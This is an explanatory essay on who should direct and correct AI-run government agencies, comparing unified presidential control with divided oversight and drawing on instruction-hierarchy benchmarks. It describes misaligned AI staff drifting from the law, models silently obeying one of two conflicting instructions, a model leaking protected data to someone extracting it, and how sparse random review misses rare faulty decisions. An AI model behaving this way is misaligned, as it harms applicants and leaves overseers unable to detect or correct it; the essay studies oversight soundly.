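# Unified control or divided oversight of AI-run government agencies

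## What does it mean for AI to run an agency, and who is supposed to control it?

A government agency carries out laws, for example by paying benefits, issuing licenses, inspecting workplaces or collecting taxes. Its officials apply the legislature's general rules to particular people. In an AI-run agency, AI systems make most of the decisions and take most of the actions that officials used to. These systems are the agency's AI staff, and they may be many copies of one model. The United States has no such agency today, but its government uses AI in thousands of smaller ways, and the United Arab Emirates has announced a plan that goes much further. Who would direct an AI-run agency and who could correct it are therefore now practical questions.

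The systems that could do this work carry out long tasks, unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops. *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), by the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, describes "agentic" AI as several coordinated agents that break a task into parts and pursue a goal over long periods with little human supervision. A person sets the goal and the boundaries but does not direct each step. The group's members, who come from several governments, think these capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

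### Principals, agents and drift

Political scientists describe delegation as a relation between a principal and an agent. The principal is a person or body with the right to direct or oversee those who act on its behalf, such as a president or a legislature. The agent does the acting. (Computer scientists also call an autonomous AI program an "agent". An AI system that decides benefit claims for a government is an agent in both senses.)

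Control is difficult because the agent usually knows more about the work than the principal does. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast made this argument about American agencies in 1987. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) cites them for the point that agencies may become more expert than the politicians who delegated the work, and that administrative procedures partly serve to narrow the gap. When an agency must keep a record and give reasons, its principals can check them.

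When the checking fails, the agency can drift away from what its principals want or the law they enacted requires, even if nobody intends it to. If managers judge a benefits office on how fast it closes cases, its staff may start turning down the claims that take longest to verify, though no legislator asked for that. AI staff could drift for similarly ordinary reasons, such as a badly worded instruction or a model update. They could also drift because they are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their principals did not intend.

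Most agencies answer to several principals, who disagree. If a president wants one thing and a statute requires another, an agency that follows the president is faithful to one principal but drifts from the law that another enacted. An instruction to stop the agency from drifting is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose wishes count.

An AI-run agency can be supervised in two broad ways. Under unified control, one office alone directs the agency and can correct it. Under divided oversight, several bodies can each inspect, block or correct it. Real governments mix the two, the American government more than most.

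### Who oversees an American agency now

Federal agencies belong to the executive branch, which the president heads. The president chooses their leaders, issues executive orders, and works through the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for the rest of the government, including rules on AI. The president gained more control over agency heads in June 2026, when, as Caputo recounts, the Supreme Court overruled the precedent that had let Congress protect the leaders of expert agencies from removal.

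Congress creates agencies by statute, funds them, and has its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Courts hear suits from people an agency has harmed and can strike down a decision or order the agency to stop. Most large agencies also have an inspector general, who audits the agency from within and reports to both its head and Congress. Employees provide an informal check when they see something wrong and go to the press or Congress.

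*SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) describes a recent example of how this works in practice at the Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small firms with loans. The Office of Management and Budget had told all agencies to publish a list of their AI uses, and the SBA posted its first in March 2026, two months late. In May the Government Accountability Office criticized the SBA's reporting, and later that month a House committee advanced a bill that would require the agency to report on its AI every year. In September the SBA's inspector general found that the agency had no finished AI strategy and had never convened its AI governance board.

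The inspector general also objected to a pilot program that was missing from the published list and uses a model to look for fraud in pandemic relief loans. OMB's rules require extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI. The inspector general thought the fraud model qualified, but SBA managers said it did not, even though it might flag people's loans as fraudulent. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, which will stay open until managers send evidence that they have acted on them.

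So four bodies pressed one agency over the same failings within a year. They found problems, including a model missing from the public list. But an inspector general can only recommend changes, and the managers who ran the fraud model were also the people who had first classified it. Having many rules does not obviously help either. ExecutiveGov's *New GAO Report Identifies 94 AI Requirements for Federal Agencies* reports that GAO counted 94 government-wide requirements on AI and ten oversight and advisory groups in the executive branch alone.

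### An agency that follows nobody, and an agency that follows one person

The first danger is an agency that no one can control any longer. Caputo traces this worry to 1887, when Congress created a commission of experts to regulate the railroads because judges and legislators could not do it quickly or skillfully enough. The experts could, but outsiders struggled to follow their work. Caputo calls this the "capability-accountability trap": government needs complexity to deal with new technology, but the people who are supposed to oversee it then can't keep up. Justice John Paul Stevens, one such overseer, admitted during the Supreme Court's deliberations over an emissions case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

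AI staff could make this worse. An administrator can trace step by step why an ordinary database gave an odd result, but Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) points out that when an AI system suggests denying someone a benefit, the reasoning may be harder to explain or reproduce. An AI-run agency might then produce tidy records and quick decisions while pursuing something that neither the president nor Congress wanted. Caputo is more hopeful, since overseers can use AI too, and a court or committee that could query a huge record with little effort would depend less on the agency's word.

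The second danger is an agency that does whatever one person tells it. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) observes that a president today oversees a large bureaucracy of people with their own motives and values. AI agents, by contrast, "may be perfectly obedient to their principal". They could apply the president's preferences to every small decision, without the reluctance that human officials sometimes feel about an order they think unlawful. They would not leak information, and they could act before a court had time to intervene. Online, they might act without revealing that they worked for the government.

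O'Keefe and colleagues do not oppose AI in government, and they grant that an obedient bureaucracy has benefits, including responsiveness to the president whom voters chose. But they fear that governments will want AI staff optimized for obedience, and they expect this to happen unless the law requires something else. Their forecast rests on reasoning about incentives, since nobody has yet run a large agency this way. It is still plausible, because most buyers want software to be obedient.

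The subject is hard because the obvious remedy for each danger makes the other worse. A president with firm control over the AI staff can correct a drifting agency, but can also use that control for personal ends. Giving Congress and the courts some control as well makes abuse harder, but the three branches may give the agency conflicting orders, and it may end up answering to none of them.

### How far automation has gone

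The best public measure of AI use in the United States government is the inventory that OMB compiles from agencies' own reports. OMB completed the latest government-wide edition, which covers 2025, in April 2026. It has 3,611 entries, and OMB's high-impact label applies to 445 of them, or 12.3 percent. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports growth of 105 percent over the previous year, while Brookings reports 69 percent. The figures differ because Government Executive uses a 2024 total of 1,757, while the Brookings percentage implies a total of about 2,130.

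Neither percentage is a good guide to how much government work AI now does. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, mainly because it changed what it reported, according to a spokeswoman cited in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many entries describe plans. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* reports that agencies have deployed or piloted 1,818 of the uses, about half. Brookings found that nearly 60 percent of the uses with a known status were still at the pilot stage or earlier.

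In other respects the inventory understates the spread of AI. It excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies need not individually list everyday uses of off-the-shelf products unless those uses are high-impact. Yet an OMB official told an audience in April that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

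The high-impact figure should also be read with care. A use counts as high-impact only if the AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that she finds this definition extremely narrow. Agencies listed another 110 uses that OMB's rules presume to be high-impact but that the agencies decided were not. More than 85 percent of the entries for high-impact uses in operation lack some of the risk information that OMB requires.

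The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, including software that summarizes clinical data and a voice bot for call centers. At the Social Security Administration, 17 uses support service delivery and benefits processing. One part of the Department of Health and Human Services has tools that search grants and job descriptions for conflicts with the president's executive orders against diversity programs. This is a small example, already in use, of AI as an instrument of presidential control. The same OMB official, Eric Ueland, suggested using AI more broadly to keep the government's management in line with "presidential direction and presidential intent".

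AI errors have drawn the most complaints in benefit decisions. Robles (2026), in *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, reports that Veterans Affairs officials insist AI will not replace the people who process claims. But employees there told Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar*, that an automated tool for speeding up claims review makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans, is testing AI in prior authorization, where an insurer approves a treatment before paying for it. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*, argue from government records that the program needs stronger legal limits. They write for a campaign group that sued for information about it.

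In all these cases the government can reply that a person remains in charge, but that reply is getting weaker. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports remarks by Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, at a conference in Washington on October 21, 2026. Rojas said that keeping a "human in the loop", a person who checks what the AI does, had become "untenable" after cuts to staff and contracts. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said. He wants AI tools to do the work and then report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring, and would let them run alone only where an agency has strong risk management. Rojas was describing a shortage and announced no policy for the department. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection told the same conference that he favors keeping humans in the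 loop.

The United Arab Emirates has announced plans that go further than any American agency's. In April 2026, its government said it would move half of its sectors and services to agentic AI within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. It will judge ministers partly on how fast they adopt the change. In May it launched four AI agents, which Dubai Media Office says cover procurement, tax auditing, customer happiness and technical support. Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* reports that 17 AI partners had joined by late November. The Emirates are a federation of monarchies, so their experience will be better evidence of whether the automation works than of how elected bodies can oversee it.

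Most AI tools that agencies use today summarize, search or flag, and an official then decides what to do. In a fully AI-run agency, the system would decide a claim and send the letter, and people would see a sample of the results or none. Many cases between these two are hard to classify. An official who signs hundreds of machine recommendations a day is formally the decision-maker, but it may be impossible to say whether any one decision rested mainly on the official's judgment or on the software's output. An agency could gradually become AI-run through staff cuts and rising workloads, without anyone having chosen to automate it.

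### An invented benefits agency

Imagine a federal agency that pays benefits to people who can no longer work. Ten thousand copies of one AI model decide its claims. Each copy reads an application, checks it against government records, asks for missing documents, approves or refuses the claim, and writes to the applicant. A few dozen people set the instructions and look at the totals. The program's statute requires the agency to treat applicants equally wherever they live.

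Suppose first that nobody gives an improper order. After an update, the model starts to treat missing paperwork as a sign of fraud, and it turns down honest applicants who have moved often or whose former employers have closed. Among ten thousand human examiners, some would be lenient, but every copy of the model makes the same error on the same day. An office with clear authority to change the instructions for every copy at once could correct this problem, called drift, most quickly.

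Now suppose that the president's office uses that authority to order extra fraud checks in the regions that voted for the opposition, and the agency holds back payment until each check is complete. The order may list the regions and mention a risk of fraud without giving the real reason. Each copy must then either break the statute by following the order or defy the president, who directs it, by refusing.

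An applicant could sue, and a court might well stop the checks. But if each copy takes half an hour per claim and works around the clock, the agency gets through a million claims in 50 hours. If a judge heard the first case a week later, the agency would already have held up payments.

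## Why might one line of authority prevent drift?

The case for putting a single office in charge of an agency is much older than AI. One reason is that an office that needs nobody's agreement can correct a mistake at once. The other is that voters can punish a leader for what the government did only if they can tell the leader was in charge, and a leader who expects punishment has a reason to keep the agency from drifting.

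### Hamilton on speed and blame

Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 70* (1788), a newspaper essay urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution, that the president should not have to share decisions with a council, as most state governors then did for some decisions. He wrote that an executive needs "energy", meaning the power to carry out decisions promptly and steadily, and that the first ingredient of energy is unity. One person, he argued, acts with "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch", and these qualities diminish as the number of people grows.

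Hamilton thought disagreement was useful in a legislature, where quick decisions are more often harmful than useful and quarrels between parties make members deliberate and restrain the majority. Once a law has passed, he thought, disagreement among the people who carry it out only delays or weakens the work. In the invented benefits agency, a single office could undo the faulty update the same afternoon, while a board of five might spend the week arguing over whether the refusals were errors.

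Hamilton called the concealment of blame one of the weightiest objections to a shared executive. When several people make a decision, each can claim that the others forced it, and few outsiders will investigate. New York's governor shared only the power of appointment with a council, and Hamilton reported that scandalous appointments had followed. The governor blamed the council, the council blamed the governor's nominations, and the public could not tell who was responsible. The head of an AI-run agency could blame even more parties, such as the company that trained the model or the office that approved the update. Clear authority over both instructions and updates would remove most of those excuses.

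Hamilton also argued, against those who feared a tyrant, that the public watches one person more closely than a group. A council of six to twelve, he thought, is small enough for an artful leader to unite, and its combined influence is then more dangerous than any single member's. The idea that the public will watch a single leader closely is hard to reconcile with his praise of secrecy. A voter may also know whom to blame for a lost war and still not know that an agency has begun refusing claims it should approve, because the evidence is spread across a million separate letters.

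People sometimes read too much into the essay. Hamilton was arguing against a council inside the executive, and he took for granted a large, separate legislature outside it. His reasoning doesn't rule out Congress or the courts checking an agency. He even approved of a royal council in Britain, because nobody could hold the king to account, so it was better to have advisers who would answer for their advice. By that logic, a single head is safe only while the public can make that person answer for the results. A president who cannot run again may not meet that condition, since voters can punish only the president's party.

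### Kagan's modern version

In *Presidential Administration* (2001), Elena Kagan applied similar reasoning to the modern bureaucracy. Kagan, who had worked on domestic policy in Bill Clinton's White House and later joined the Supreme Court, described how presidents had come to steer agencies that Congress had set up to make their own decisions. Ronald Reagan ordered executive agencies to send their major regulations to the Office of Management and Budget for review. Clinton kept the review, but he also sent agency heads formal directives about what to work on and announced the results as his own when they had finished.

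The announcements matter to the argument about blame because a president who has presented a tobacco rule to the country as a personal achievement cannot easily disown it later. Kagan argued that presidential control makes the bureaucracy more transparent and more responsive to the public than other forms of control do, and that a president can overcome officials' inertia. Scholars who had watched Reagan assumed that White House supervision would mostly block regulation, but Clinton, facing a hostile Congress, used it to produce regulation. A single line of authority can therefore serve opposite policies, depending on who holds the office.

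Supporters of unitary executive theory reach a similar conclusion from the text of the US Constitution, which they read as requiring the president to control everyone who exercises executive power. Kagan's legal claim was instead about how to read statutes. She accepted that Congress may shield agencies from the president, but argued that when Congress gives a power to an ordinary executive official, courts should usually assume that the president may direct its use. She based this partly on the practical benefits of presidential control, which makes her case easier to test than one based on the founders' intentions.

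Kagan also granted that no president, even with a large staff, could supervise more than part of what agencies do. Her article was mainly about regulation, and Pierce (2026), in a working paper on its durability, points out that she gave only a few paragraphs to adjudication, the deciding of individual cases. Adjudication is most of what a benefits agency does. For a president, announcing a general rule on disability payments and taking the credit or blame for it is very different from directing which applicants get paid.

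### Do voters punish the leader in charge?

Hamilton's and Kagan's arguments both depend on voters noticing what agencies do. Nicholas Bednar (2025), in *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*, reviews research suggesting that they mostly don't. People know little about agencies, even ones whose programs have helped them a great deal. Voters may punish leaders when a government failure hits their health or income, and they reward spending on disaster relief but not on disaster preparedness. Presidents seem to have understood this. In a survey of federal executives that Bednar cites, half said the White House made little or no effort to ensure that their agency had what it needed.

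Elections are a reasonable check on conspicuous failure but a poor one on quiet drift. They are also blunt, because each voter must judge four years of government with a single vote. Caputo argues that being able to identify who is responsible for a decision is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, a distinction the argument about blame tends to blur. Someone must also understand the decision and be able to do something about it. He reads the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on the removal of agency heads as an attempt to make responsibility easier to trace. He agrees with the Court that accountability has eroded, but thinks its remedy sacrifices too much expertise.

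I don't think this evidence is enough to reject the claim about voters. Bednar doesn't reject it either, and wants the public to hold presidents accountable for how they manage agencies.

The public cannot punish anyone for an agency's drift if it cannot tell who was in charge. But knowing who was in charge does not by itself lead anyone to check whether the agency has drifted.

### The argument on a line from 0 to 10

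Political scientists have made the argument about correction more precise. Suppose a benefits agency's generosity is measured from 0 to 10, where 0 means paying only the clearest claims and 10 means paying almost everyone who applies. The president wants 0 and Congress wants 10, and they compromised on a statute that sets it at 5. The agency's staff, human or AI, lean toward 7. Each side prefers outcomes closer to its own ideal point.

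The numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows two articles by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987 and 1989) and Hammond and Knott's *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?* (1996). *The Political Economy of Law*, a later survey by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast under the joint name McNollgast, describes the method as sequential game theory, in which players move in turn and each anticipates the next player's move. Here the agency sets a policy, and its overseers then decide whether to change it.

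Suppose the president and Congress must both agree to overturn the agency's decision, as they normally must to pass a new statute. The agency chooses 7. The president proposes going back to 5, but that would move policy from 3 points away from Congress's favorite to 5 points away, so Congress refuses. Congress proposes 9, and the president refuses because 9 is farther than 7 from the president's favorite. Any move from 7 would leave one of them worse off, so the agency's choice stands.

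The president and Congress had agreed on 5, but they cannot restore it because drift has made one of them better off, and that one would have to consent. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast therefore looked at what politicians can do in advance. According to Bednar's summary of their 1989 article, presidents and Congress use administrative procedure to keep an agency close to the wishes of the coalition that created it. For instance, they might specify in the statute whom the agency must hear and what evidence it must consider.

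If the president alone can correct the agency, the president moves policy to 0 whatever the staff choose. This eliminates the 7-point drift from the president, but it leaves policy 5 points from the statute, while the disobedient agency had been only 2 points away. If Congress alone had the same power, it would move policy to 10, which is also 5 points from the statute. The same problem arises with any single overseer who wants something other than what the law requires.

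At 0, the agency has not drifted from its leader, but it is further from the law than it was at 7. A president could truthfully say that unified control had ended the agency's disobedience, even though it had also made the agency less lawful, as a member of Congress could correctly object.

Court review changes the result considerably. Suppose a court strikes down any policy more than one point from the statute, leaving only policies from 4 to 6. An agency that only the president and Congress together can overturn will choose 6, the closest it can get to 7, while a president with sole control will choose 4.

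| Who can correct the agency | Resulting policy | Distance from the president | Distance from the statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| President and Congress, jointly | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| President alone | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| President and Congress, jointly, plus a court | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| President alone, plus a court | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Probably the best argument for unified control is that, with a court reviewing agency decisions, it upholds the law at least as well as divided oversight and gives more influence to the president whom voters most recently chose. A defender of unified control can welcome judicial review and argue that the president should have all the influence the statute leaves open.

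The result then depends on whether someone sues, whether the judges can tell a 3 from a 4, and whether they rule in time. If the court takes two years of a four-year term to act, a president in sole control can hold policy at 0 for two years and then at 4 for two more, an average of 3 points from the statute. Under joint control, policy would be at 7 for the first two years and then at 6, an average of 1.5 points away.

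### Which kinds of drift does unified control stop?

Hammond and Knott put the president, Congress, legal constraints and the agency into one model, and find that who controls the agency depends on where each actor stands. If the president moves to 4 and Congress to 6, an agency that sets policy at 7 can be overruled even under joint control, because both overseers prefer 6. The agency has more freedom when its overseers are further apart. It can set policy almost anywhere when they are 10 points apart, but has very little room when they are 2 points apart.

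The same reasoning applies to AI staff whose aims are badly wrong. If they began sending payments to dead people, the president and Congress would both want them to stop, so requiring joint agreement would delay the correction but not prevent it. Hamilton's point about speed still favors a single office, especially when thousands of copies are making the same mistake. But the formal argument for unified control applies mainly to smaller deviations, on which the principals disagree.

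The faulty update that refuses honest applicants is a harder case because it moves policy toward 0, and a president who wants 0 has little reason to fix it quickly. One office with full authority will correct drift it dislikes, but it may leave alone, or fail to look for, an error that suits it.

So far the president has noticed and corrected everything without effort, which no real president can do, as Kagan conceded. Suppose instead that dealing with the agency takes enough effort that the president will do it only to move policy by more than 3 points. The agency can then settle at 3, and the president will leave it there, because moving it to 0 would gain just 3 points. At 3, policy is 2 points from the statute, the same distance as under joint control. Because presidents have limited attention, agencies may thus have stayed closer to the law than the president's formal powers would suggest.

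AI staff could reduce that cost sharply because one instruction can reach every copy. In this example, policy approaches zero as the cost does. This assumes that the AI staff follow the single office's instructions, which researchers can test by giving models conflicting instructions.

### What happens when an agency cannot do the work

The line from 0 to 10 also leaves out competence. An order to move to 0 achieves nothing if the agency can't carry it out. The Department of Homeland Security had no central policy office until 2005, and Bednar recounts that it sent even minor decisions to the White House, including the choice of uniforms for border guards. The department had little ability to develop policy, despite the White House's extensive control over it.

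Bednar, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, tried to measure how much this matters. He defines control as the ability to direct an agency's capacity toward one's preferred policies. Policymaking capacity is the expertise, experience and teamwork needed to make policy. He estimated it from more than 115 million personnel records covering 1998 to 2021. For each agency and year, he combined the number of employees in policymaking jobs, their share of the white-collar workforce, their education, their length of service and their pay. This gave 5,590 yearly scores for 261 agencies, with an average of zero and a range from −2.38 to 3.59.

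He used a 2020 survey, with answers from 492 federal executives involved in making regulations, to find out who sets agencies' agendas. In ordinary executive agencies, they ranked political appointees, the White House and the Office of Management and Budget as the most influential. About 77 percent of respondents in those agencies said the policy agenda had changed moderately or significantly after Donald Trump's first inauguration, compared with 60 percent in independent commissions. Only 9 percent of the executives who received the wider survey completed it, and the questions on rulemaking covered a single presidency. But a similar survey in 2014, under Barack Obama, found that appointees and the White House had the most influence over executive agencies' policies then too.

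Bednar then followed 5,161 proposed regulations from 152 agencies during the first terms of George W. Bush, Obama and Trump. Agencies finished about 64 percent of them before the term ended. He used a Cox model to estimate what made an agency more likely to finish a pending regulation at any given moment. He measured capacity before each president took office, so that the president's own hiring could not distort the result. He measured control indirectly, by how far the agency's legal structure insulates its leaders from the president and how far the agency's political leanings are from the president's.

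At any given time, a high-capacity agency, one standard deviation above average, was 57 percent more likely to finish a regulation, while a low-capacity agency was about 26 percent less likely. Capacity also predicted completion when Bednar looked only at executive agencies, and again when he looked only at agencies whose work the president had publicly made a priority.

He also concludes that presidents struggle in low-capacity agencies whether or not they have significant control over them, but his evidence for this is much weaker than his evidence that capacity matters. The conclusion depends on whether the benefit of control shrinks as capacity falls, and Bednar reports that the estimates for that are statistically significant in only one of his three models, the one that includes all the regulations. Its coefficients imply that one extra point of legal independence, on a scale of about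 three points, makes completion 26 percent less likely at any moment in a high-capacity agency but only 4 percent less likely in a low-capacity one. Among executive agencies alone, the pattern reverses, with reductions of 18 percent in high-capacity agencies and 31 percent in low-capacity ones. Bednar suggests, reasonably, that this sample contains too little variation in independence to give a precise answer.

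The share of regulations that agencies finish also measures only whether presidents get what they want, not whether agencies follow the statute. Agencies in Trump's first term finished 68 percent of their regulations, more than under Bush or Obama. Yet the administration lost 78 percent of the claims that challengers brought against its policies under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on how agencies make decisions. Bednar blames the losses on the administration's habit of bypassing career staff.

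### Would AI staff supply the missing capacity?

Low-capacity agencies lack, among other things, enough people to read and write. When the Food and Drug Administration proposed tobacco regulations in the 1990s, it received more than 710,000 comments, and Bednar notes that it needed a separate warehouse and dozens of temporary workers on two shifts to get through them. Caputo describes a recent air pollution standard that took three years to change one number and drew about 700,000 comments. He thinks current AI systems can search, summarize and classify such material well enough to be useful, provided agencies test them in each field and monitor them.

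Other kinds of capacity are harder to replace. Experienced officials learn which evidence to trust and which procedures will survive a lawsuit, and much of that knowledge isn't written down. AI staff might pick it up from past case files, but someone has to check whether they have. Caputo observes that the federal government is cutting its expert workforce just as it adopts AI. If the experts leave before anyone has checked, the agency may produce far more decisions with nobody left who can recognize the bad ones.

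Bednar's scores can't settle the question because they are based on degrees, years of service and salaries, which AI models don't have, and his data end in 2021. He also designed the scores for policymaking and warns against using them for other tasks, such as distributing benefits. A useful test would compare AI staff with the officials they replaced on how accurate their decisions are and how often those decisions survive appeal.

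AI could undermine one of Bednar's main conclusions, that there is a tradeoff between political control of an agency and its capacity. Independent commissions averaged 0.41 on his capacity scale, against −0.07 for executive agencies. He suspects this is partly because skilled people want some say in their work. Research he cites found that federal employees who saw their agency as highly politicized were a third more likely to say they intended to leave. A president who wanted a capable agency therefore had to leave its experts some discretion.

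AI staff will not quit if the White House stops listening to them, so a president could direct every decision and still keep a capable workforce. That would remove Bednar's practical objection to unified control, but it would also remove a reason presidents have had for restraint. In the example of the line, a president who wants 0 would have an agency able to deliver 0 in every case, even though the statute still requires 5.

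## Does a single commander keep AI staff on course?

A single office can stop AI staff from drifting only if they follow its instructions and it finds out when they don't. Researchers have tested how well models follow instructions by giving them conflicting ones. Whether an overseer would discover a failure depends on how much of the agency's work anyone can read and whether the models behave the same way when nobody is testing them.

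### Which instruction wins when nobody has ranked them?

An AI system takes in text from many sources, such as the operator's standing policy, a user's request, a document it has looked up or a note it saved earlier. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, built a benchmark called WhoWins to test which instruction a model follows when these sources conflict. It has 1,080 short tasks, each with up to five conflicting instructions. In one task, five sources each specified a different capitalization style for the same data. The researchers kept the wording fixed, moved the instructions around, and scored nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

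Position strongly affected which instruction the models followed. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first 72 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the model, but only 23 to 63 percent of the time when the instructions were in separate messages. These figures exclude replies that followed none of the instructions. When an operator's policy at the start of the conversation conflicted with a later instruction, each of the 12 models from the Chinese Qwen family followed the later instruction in most cases. The other two models, both gpt-oss, mostly followed the policy, as OpenAI had trained them to put the operator's messages above the user's.

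This matters for unified control because one office can easily contradict itself. Suppose the office that runs the benefits agency adds a correction at the end of a long list of standing instructions. In the experiment, when the system message, where operators put their instructions, contained two conflicting lines, the AI followed the second only 11 to 36 percent of the time. At those rates, the agency's AI staff would usually follow the old rule instead of the correction. The two lines in the experiment had different labels, though, and the AI would probably follow a correction more often if it explicitly canceled the old rule.

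The models' replies also rarely mentioned the conflict. Laddha and colleagues searched the replies for wording that flagged or hedged it. In two-way conflicts, no model used such wording in more than 2.92 percent of the replies that followed one of the instructions, though the keyword search may have missed unusual phrasings. A clerk with two contradictory memos might ask a supervisor which one to follow, but these models usually followed one without flagging the conflict, so whoever wrote the other instruction would not learn from the reply that it had not been followed.

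### How well do models follow a stated ranking?

An order of precedence determines whose instruction prevails when instructions conflict. Laddha and colleagues tested a simple one by tagging each instruction with a number from 1 to 6 and telling the models that the lower number takes priority. Among replies that followed either instruction, the largest Qwen model obeyed the rule 76 percent of the time, and 95 percent when it could reason before answering. If replies that followed neither instruction are counted as failures, no model reliably kept even two ranks in order 95 percent of the time.

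Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) raised the number of ranks to as many as 12 in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*. Their benchmark, ManyIH-Bench, has 853 tasks. In about half of them, the model solves a small programming problem under 12 ranked style instructions, some of which conflict. One might require tabs and another four spaces. The code must work and obey the highest-ranked instruction in each conflict. The other tasks come from the instructions of 46 real AI agents, with extra conflicts added and up to seven ranks. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 13 models, passing 42.7 percent of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4 percent. Google and OpenAI have released stronger models since.

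A model can score about 40 percent and still obey the wrong authority far less than 60 percent of the time, because it must follow every winning instruction to pass a task. The tasks taken from real agents have about 13 such instructions each. A model that followed each of 13 instructions 93 percent of the time, independently, would pass only 39 percent of such tasks (0.93¹³ ≈ 0.39). Some failures also have nothing to do with rank.

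Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of conflict better in a second experiment, which kept the number of winning instructions fixed and added losing ones. Accuracy fell by 7 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model, when they went from six ranks without conflicts to 12 ranks with up to 11 conflicts. They note that OpenAI had reported more than 99 percent accuracy for GPT-5 on tests with only two levels.

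More reasoning generally helped. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5 percent of the programming tasks with none and 60.9 percent with a lot. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each lost about 8 points when Zhang and colleagues changed the notation so that the highest number won instead of the lowest, even though the ranking itself stayed the same. An agency would therefore have to test the exact wording of its order of precedence, and again after each model update.

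### Would removing the other overseers help?

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an experiment on unified control. Its benchmark, Muses-Bench, tested 26 models, each working for several people at once. In one test, the model has to choose between conflicting requests, such as a chief executive's order to halt a project and an engineer's request to continue it, and then carry out the one it accepts.

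The best models were good at choosing which requests to accept. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both accepting the wrong requests and rejecting the right ones. Conflict between people had a larger effect on how well models carried out their instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so correctly 94.2 percent of the time when people agreed and 86.8 percent when they didn't. GLM-5.3, which had the best average over the whole benchmark, dropped only 3 points.

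Yang and colleagues then reran the tests on four older models with only one person speaking. If competing speakers were the only problem, every model should have improved on every task.

| Model | Carrying out the top person's request | Keeping data from an unauthorized person | Scheduling a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −7.1 | +11.2 | +23.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.3 | −31.9 | +31.5 |
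| GPT-4o-mini | +5.8 | −4.2 | +26.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | +11.0 | −8.5 | +21.4 |

*Change in score, in points, when only one person speaks to the model. The meeting figures are for tests in which people disclosed all their availability at the start.*

The best evidence for a single commander comes from scheduling tests. Every model did much better when one organizer spoke for everyone, and the gains ranged from 15 to 32 points once the researchers included tests in which people revealed their availability only when asked. But that organizer answered from the participants' own calendars and so passed on their constraints faithfully. A president who wants something different from what Congress enacted has a reason not to relay the law's requirements accurately.

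The results for confidential data point the other way. GPT-5.2 leaked protected information in 32 percent of conversations when it was alone with someone trying to extract it. It leaked none when legitimate users were also present, and Yang and colleagues think the presence of those users helped keep the model to the policy. Their presence also made GPT-5.2 too cautious, since it served legitimate users much better when they were alone with it.

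These experiments support a clear order of precedence more than they support a sole overseer. A rule might put the statute first, then court orders, then the president's instructions within those limits. Congress, the courts and the president would all still have authority, and the rule would determine whose instruction the AI staff should follow in each conflict. Even a sole overseer would need a similar rule to determine whether today's order overrides last year's policy. The ranking should be short because accuracy falls as ranks and conflicts multiply. Unified control does usually produce fewer conflicts, because fewer people give instructions.

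The evidence for an order of precedence also has limits. Yang and colleagues gave four models a verified list of everyone's authority and a procedure for resolving conflicts. This raised Qwen3-30B's score by 7 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 6. The changes for the other two models were too small to be sure of. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did worse when a person with a junior job title held the highest authority, which would be a problem if an inspector general had to overrule a cabinet secretary.

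The conflicts in all three benchmarks were also much more obvious than legal ones. An instruction to use tabs clearly conflicts with one to use spaces, but an order for extra fraud checks in certain regions may or may not conflict with a statute that requires equal treatment. A model has to recognize the conflict before any ranking can help.

### How much can a commander see?

If the AI staff accept one office's authority without question but are misaligned in some small way, the office can correct only the problems it sees.

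Suppose a larger version of the invented benefits agency makes a million decisions a day, and human reviewers read 2,000 of them, chosen at random. After an update, the model wrongly refuses one claim in every 10,000, so the agency makes 100 bad decisions a day. Because the reviewers read only 0.2 percent of the files, they can expect to see one bad decision every five days on average.

The chance that they see at least one bad refusal on a given day is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. On average it takes them five or six days, and by then the agency has wrongly refused about 550 people. Even then they may not realize what they have found, because if they come across ten ordinary mistakes a day, this will look like another one. For a 95 percent chance of seeing a bad refusal within a day, they would have to read about 29,500 files.

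Random checks work much better on large faults. If the update caused one wrongful refusal in every 100 claims, the reviewers would see about 20 of them on the first day. Complaints also help, since honest applicants have good reason to appeal a refusal. But people rarely complain about receiving money they aren't entitled to, so an equally rare fault that caused wrong payments could last far longer.

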